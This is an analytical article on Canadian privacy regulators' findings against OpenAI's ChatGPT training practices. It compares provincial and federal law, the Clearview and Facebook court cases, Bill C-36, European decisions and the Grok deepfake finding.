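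The hardest problem for businesses is that the four regulators reached different conclusions. Mondaq's *Actionable Privacy Practice Takeaways From The Joint Investigation Of OpenAI* advises developers to work out which provincial laws apply to them and to expect that a practice may be lawful under one law but not another. This advice is useful for notices and default settings, which a company can change for one province, but much less useful for training data, because a company cannot realistically build separate models for Ontario, where PIPEDA applies, and British Columbia.

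The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's complaint that no developer could ask billions of people for consent is therefore most persuasive in British Columbia and Alberta. Regulators there may have read their statutes correctly, but a company has little incentive to improve if a finding leaves it no practical way to comply.

Scassa sees the result as a setback for joint investigations, which were supposed to give businesses a common interpretation of similar laws. She notes that Quebec's Act, the only one of the provincial laws overhauled recently, was the least favourable to OpenAI. She thinks people could take this as evidence either that the newer law protects privacy better or that it creates needless barriers to new technology.

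Quebec was probably not the least favourable, however. The CAI accepted OpenAI's changes on three issues, and several of its remaining objections are easy to fix. OpenAI could turn training off by default, show a notice earlier and tell users about its archive. Documenting what thousands of websites told their users would be much harder, but the CAI asked only for reasonable measures. British Columbia and Alberta gave OpenAI no comparable list of things to fix.

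Privacy advocates have a different reason to be dissatisfied. OpenAI released ChatGPT first, dealt with many of the privacy problems later, kept the data, and received no financial penalty. Diane McLeod, Alberta's commissioner, found it "very troubling" that the company had apparently not given enough thought to privacy law, and said that privacy "cannot be an afterthought". Another developer could conclude from the outcome that treating privacy as an afterthought is commercially viable.

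The investigation was also slow. The regulators opened it within months of ChatGPT's launch, and in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026), Dufresne said that they had "identified emerging privacy issues early". But by the time they published their findings, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were no longer available in ChatGPT, and many people had used them without learning that regulators considered their training unlawful.

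The best defence of the federal approach is that a court case would probably have taken even longer. The federal regulator published its findings against Facebook in 2019, and the dispute was still before the Supreme Court in 2026. If OpenAI's filter works as described, its newer models learned far fewer private names before any judge had ruled. People whose names the filter masks have benefited from this approach, but the regulators still need to find out how many names it misses.

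## Court cases, law reform and European decisions that bear on the findings

The findings on OpenAI are based on statutes and court rulings that could still change. Clearview AI is challenging the rules on scraping in three provinces, and the Supreme Court of Canada is considering what counts as meaningful consent. A bill before Parliament would allow some uses of personal information without consent, as European law already does.

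### Clearview AI in three provinces

The facial recognition company Clearview is challenging the orders that the Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec regulators issued against it in 2021. It argues that it did not need consent because the billions of photographs it copied from the web were publicly available.

| Province | What the courts have decided | Next step | What it could change for OpenAI |
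|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta | The Court of King's Bench upheld the order in May 2025 but struck out part of the definition of publicly available information | Court of Appeal hearing listed for 9 October 2026 | Whether OpenAI needs consent for posts that people wrote about themselves |
| British Columbia | The Court of Appeal upheld the order in February 2026 | Clearview asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal in April 2026 | Whether provincial law covers data collected before ChatGPT's launch, and how narrow the public-information exception is |
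| Quebec | The Court of Québec ruled in March 2025 on confidentiality and sealing | A ruling on the order itself | Nothing yet |

The Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface* explains that the Quebec ruling, 2025 QCCQ 982, decided only Clearview's request to keep material in the case confidential, which the court granted in part. Because the ruling did not decide on scraping, it neither supports nor weakens the CAI's view that information does not become legally public merely because it is online.

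### Why OpenAI has more to gain in Alberta than Clearview

In the Alberta case, Justice Colin Feasby struck out the list of examples in the definition of a publication. He reasoned that ordinary search engines also copy personal information from the web and cannot ask everyone's permission, so the consent rule limited freedom of expression more than necessary.

Clearview still lost because the regulator had also found that the company had no reasonable purpose for collecting images of people's faces. That finding was enough to uphold the order even with a wider exception.

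OpenAI is in a different position because all four regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was a proper purpose. If the Court of Appeal agrees with Feasby, OpenAI could argue that it does not need consent in Alberta for a recipe or film review that someone posted openly. It would still have to show that it collected no more than was reasonable. It failed to do that for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but its filtering tool gives it a better case for later models. The wider exception would not cover the forum post about Anna Novak, because somebody else wrote it.

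A ruling the other way would take away OpenAI's best way to scrape lawfully in the province. OIPC Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021), a case page that the office updates, lists the October hearing date. The law firm Fasken (2026) reported no decision in its round-up of Canadian privacy news for November, so the appeal was probably still undecided at the start of December.

The law firm McInnes Cooper notes in *Alberta Privacy Law Unconstitutional* that the Alberta ruling does not bind the federal regulator, but considers it relevant to PIPEDA and AI. PIPEDA's regulations define a publication using much the same examples as Alberta's, and also require that the person provided the information, so a company could bring a similar constitutional challenge to the federal rule.

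### What the British Columbia appeal supports

The Court of Appeal for British Columbia ruled on territorial reach and left the province's narrow exception for public information in place. The ruling on reach matters more to the case against OpenAI because it is the best authority on data gathered before ChatGPT's launch. According to Canadian Lawyer, Clearview did not dispute that the law applied while it was marketing its service in the province, so the contested part of the ruling concerned collection alone.

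According to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), Clearview applied for permission to appeal on 20 April, and both sides had filed their arguments by early June. By late June, the court had not decided whether to hear the case. If it refuses, the ruling will remain binding on British Columbia's lower courts. The regulators could lose their strongest precedent on pre-launch data if the court takes the case, although Quebec's argument, which is based on where people live, does not depend on that precedent.

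An Alberta judge struck out wording that kept most of the open web outside the exception, while the British Columbia courts left a similar exclusion in place. A company that trains one model for the whole country cannot easily comply with both results, which gives the Supreme Court a reason to take the case.

### Facebook and people who never saw the terms

The Facebook case concerns "thisisyourdigitallife", a quiz app launched on Facebook in November 2013. Only 272 Canadians installed it, but Facebook estimated that the app may have received data about more than 600,000, according to CIPPIC (2026), a public interest law clinic that intervened in the appeal. Most of those people were friends of users who had installed it.

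The federal regulator found that Facebook had broken PIPEDA. The Federal Court dismissed its application in 2023 for lack of evidence, and the Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2024. The Supreme Court now has two questions to answer, which Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court* (2026) sets out:

- What must an organisation do to obtain meaningful consent?
- How closely must it monitor third parties to which it discloses personal information?

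The consent question bears most directly on OpenAI. As Cambridge LLP (2025) explains, the Federal Court of Appeal asked what a reasonable person would have understood, which a judge can often decide by reading the company's policies, and did not require the regulator to produce experts or survey users. It also held that app users' friends had no chance to give meaningful consent, because they never dealt with the app.

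If the Supreme Court upholds that reasoning, the findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 will be more secure, but the ruling could undermine the federal regulator's decision to accept implied consent for later models. If the friends did not consent, even though they had joined Facebook and accepted its general terms, it is hard to see how Anna did, since she accepted nothing from OpenAI and does not know that her neighbour's post exists.

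The Federal Court of Appeal also wrote that Facebook "can and should be expected to adapt its privacy measures as time goes on". In the court's view, a company must do more as people learn more about the risks. The federal regulator also relied on change over time, but in OpenAI's favour, reasoning that the public had become familiar with AI training. The two views are compatible, but a court that emphasises the company's duty might give less weight to public familiarity.

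If Facebook wins because the regulator needed better evidence, OpenAI would benefit in any future court case, because the regulators who investigated it cited no survey of what people expected when they posted online and never saw the training data. Some of their reasoning on proportionality would also become less secure, because it relied on the Federal Court of Appeal's ruling.

The monitoring question matters less for OpenAI because the main complaint against it concerns data it took in, whereas Facebook gave data to outside apps. A broad duty to monitor could still affect forums and publishers that license text to AI developers.

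At the hearing on 19 March 2026, the judges repeatedly challenged Facebook's lawyer on whether the company's policies allowed meaningful consent (Swift, 2026, *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court*). However, judges' questions don't reliably predict how they will rule. The Supreme Court of Canada docket listed no judgment as of 7 September, and Fasken's November round-up did not report one either.

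### Bill C-36

On 15 June 2026, five weeks after the OpenAI findings, the federal government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, presented it as the government's third attempt at reform in six years, after two earlier bills failed to pass. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children’s data, right to request deletion* (2026) reports that the bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for children's information.

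Consent would remain the general rule, and express consent the default. But section 18(3) would let a company collect, use or disclose personal information without consent if its legitimate interest outweighs any reasonably foreseeable harm to the person. Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026) lists the other requirements:

1. A reasonable person would expect the company to use the information for that activity.
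2. The company does not use it to influence the person's behaviour or decisions.
3. The company describes its interest in writing and carries out a privacy impact assessment.
4. It takes reasonable measures to prevent or reduce the harms that the assessment identifies.

Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) cites training AI models on publicly accessible information as an example of the problems the broader exceptions are meant to address.

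OpenAI probably could not have relied on the new rule for GPT-3.5. The regulators found that people could not reasonably have expected OpenAI to train a model on their old posts, so the company would have failed the first requirement. It also took few measures to protect the people whose information was in its web data.

For a current model, OpenAI could cite its filtering tool and the federal regulator's view that expectations have changed, which is much the same evidence that persuaded the regulator to accept implied consent. But OpenAI would have to assess the risks before collecting the data and give the regulator its written record of the assessment on request. Osler also explains that a company could not rely on implied consent for anything it does under the legitimate interests exception. The law would then no longer treat Anna as having agreed to something she had never heard of.

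### De-identified data, deletion and fines

Another exception in the bill covers the use of de-identified information for "internal research, analysis and development", which Osler thinks could include machine learning. OpenAI might argue that its filter de-identifies web pages by masking names, but the exception covers only the use of information, not its collection, so OpenAI would still need another legal basis for copying the pages. Building a chatbot for the public also probably does not count as internal development.

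The bill would give people an express right to have a company delete or anonymise their information, including when the company collected it unlawfully. In that case, the company could not refuse merely because deletion would be costly. But companies would not have to delete information that they had de-identified. If OpenAI masked Anna's name in its training copy, it could probably keep that copy. Anna could still ask OpenAI to delete the raw page with her name on it, but OpenAI would have to find the page first.

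The regulator could propose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with C$20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be C$600 million. Courts could impose fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of revenue for the most serious offences. These penalties would give AI developers a much stronger reason than PIPEDA does to fix privacy problems before launching a product.

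The penalties would not apply retroactively to the original training of GPT-3.5, and they may not take effect for several years. McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-36 And The Workplace* (2026) reports that the bill was still at second reading in the House of Commons on 16 November. Law professor Michael Geist estimates it will take effect around 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

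One cause of delay is that the government wants a new body, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, to enforce the law. The commission would take over private-sector privacy from Dufresne's office, but a separate online harms bill, C-34, would have to create it first. Companies could ask the commission to review penalties and orders, and then appeal to the Federal Court.

### Arguments over the bill

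The Canadian Civil Liberties Association argues in *Proposed Bill C-36, Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* that the bill would erode privacy rights and that many of its supposed benefits, such as deletion, restate existing law. PIPEDA does already require deletion in some cases, but the power to issue orders and seek large penalties would be a real change.

The effect of the legitimate interests exception is harder to judge. It would let companies use information about people who had not agreed and might have refused, but it would also require an assessment that OpenAI did not have to show anyone before launching ChatGPT. Whether people end up better protected will depend on how strictly the new regulator examines those assessments and whether it has enough technical staff to test a company's claims about a tool like OpenAI's filter.

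The exception may also help the law survive a challenge like Clearview's. The government's Charter statement on the bill, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), accepts that restrictions on personal information could limit commercial expression. It defends them as proportionate, partly because the bill lets companies use information without consent in some circumstances. Feasby's main objection to the Alberta rule was that it left too little room for such uses. The statement does not mention his ruling or discuss scraping.

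Bill C-36 would leave the British Columbia and Alberta Acts as they are. In 2024, a committee of Alberta's legislature recommended modernising that province's Act, and British Columbia's commissioner has asked for legal grounds other than consent. Until the provinces change their Acts, a developer could have a lawful basis for scraping under federal law but not under provincial law.

### Italy's action against ChatGPT

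In March 2023, before Canada opened its investigation, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored access about a month later, after giving people more information and a way to object to the use of their data for training.

The Garante told OpenAI to choose either consent or legitimate interests as its legal basis for training, and ruled out the argument that training was necessary to perform a contract with users. The legitimate interests option gave OpenAI a route to compliance that didn't require contacting everyone on the web, which was a practical advantage over the Canadian rules.

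In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had not been transparent enough, had failed to report a data breach and had no proper system for checking users' ages. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

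The annulment of Italy's fine shows regulators that a court may overturn a large penalty. It does not establish that OpenAI's training was lawful, since a court can annul a penalty for reasons unrelated to the merits. It also does not affect the Canadian findings, which rest on different statutes. It does support the federal regulator's decision to negotiate, because Italy pursued a fine for years without collecting it, while Canada obtained promises but no money.

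### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

The Garante and its counterparts in other countries belong to the European Data Protection Board, which issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. Ireland's regulator had asked for it. The Board confirmed that a developer may be able to rely on legitimate interests to train a model, if it passes three tests:

1. It has a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as developing a chatbot.
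2. It needs the personal data for that purpose and could not achieve it in a less intrusive way.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data do not override its own.

People's reasonable expectations matter in the third test. The Board listed factors to consider, including where the data came from, the website's privacy settings, and whether people knew their information was online. A developer can improve its case by leaving out certain sources, masking identities or letting people object before training begins.

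These factors closely resemble those the Canadian federal regulator used to decide whether OpenAI had implied consent. Unlike the Canadian regulator, a European regulator can find that Anna did not agree and still ask whether the company's reasons are good enough.

The Board also addressed what should happen to a model after unlawful training, a question the Canadian regulators left open. It wrote that regulators can impose fines, restrict the processing, or order a company to delete part of the dataset or even the model. If the developer has made the model anonymous, however, its later use may be lawful despite the unlawful training. To count as anonymous, a model must be very unlikely to reveal personal data from its training set, whether someone tries to extract the data or asks an ordinary question. That standard is demanding, given how much text researchers have recovered from production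 models.

### One post under consent and legitimate interests

Suppose OpenAI copies two old web pages to train a current model, and its filter masks the names before training. One page is a recipe that its author signed, and the other is the neighbour's post about Anna's illness.

| Law | What OpenAI has to show | The recipe | The post about Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA, as the federal regulator applies it | It has reduced the risk enough to rely on implied consent | Allowed | Apparently allowed, if the safeguards work well overall |
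| BC Act | The person consented in a way that the Act recognises | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Bill C-36 | Its interest outweighs foreseeable harm, and a reasonable person would expect the use | Probably allowed | Doubtful |
| European law | It needs the data for a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not override, and meets stricter rules for health data | Probably allowed | Disputed |

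European law is not more permissive in every respect. A legitimate interest is not enough to justify using health information, which generally requires explicit consent or another specific exception. One exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. Anna did not publish her diagnosis, and the Board's ChatGPT taskforce wrote in 2024 that information does not meet this condition just because it is accessible online.

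OpenAI could argue that it does not look for health information and cannot find all of it in advance. A court in Cologne accepted a similar argument in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. That was a preliminary ruling in one country, so the question remains open in Europe.

People can also object when a European company relies on legitimate interests to use their data, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Osler's list of conditions for Canada's proposed exception does not include this right. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness said during Parliament's study of the previous reform bill that legitimate interests are the main legal basis for AI training data in Europe, but that European law attaches many more protections to them than the Canadian proposal did. That criticism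 still partly applies to Bill C-36, although the bill adds a formal impact assessment.

### The Grok finding

On 11 June 2026, four days before the government introduced Bill C-36, Dufresne reported on sexual deepfakes made with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had given Grok pictures of real people, mostly women and children, and it had produced sexualised versions. Researchers estimated that at one point it generated well over 6,000 such images an hour. Dufresne found that xAI and X Corp., which runs the social media platform X, had broken PIPEDA, according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026).

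The federal regulator again asked whether the companies had "valid consent" to collect, use and disclose personal information. The legal requirement was the same as in the OpenAI case, but the facts made implied consent much harder to establish. Someone who posts a holiday photograph does not imply that she agrees to a stranger making a sexual image of her, even though she may have some idea that companies train models on public pictures. A deepfake also has to show a recognizable person, so a developer cannot solve the problem by masking her identity, as OpenAI does with names in text.

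The Grok finding is therefore consistent with the federal regulator's approach to OpenAI, but it doesn't test the weakest part of that approach, the idea that public familiarity can support consent from people who never knew their information was being used. Safeguards had a large effect on both outcomes. OpenAI had a filtering tool and made promises that the regulator accepted, while Dufresne considered xAI's changes inadequate.

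He had recommended that the companies suspend the image tool until they fixed it. They refused, and he said, "I can't force them to do it." He used the case to ask for the power to issue fines and binding orders. The bill that followed would give those powers to the new commission instead of his office.
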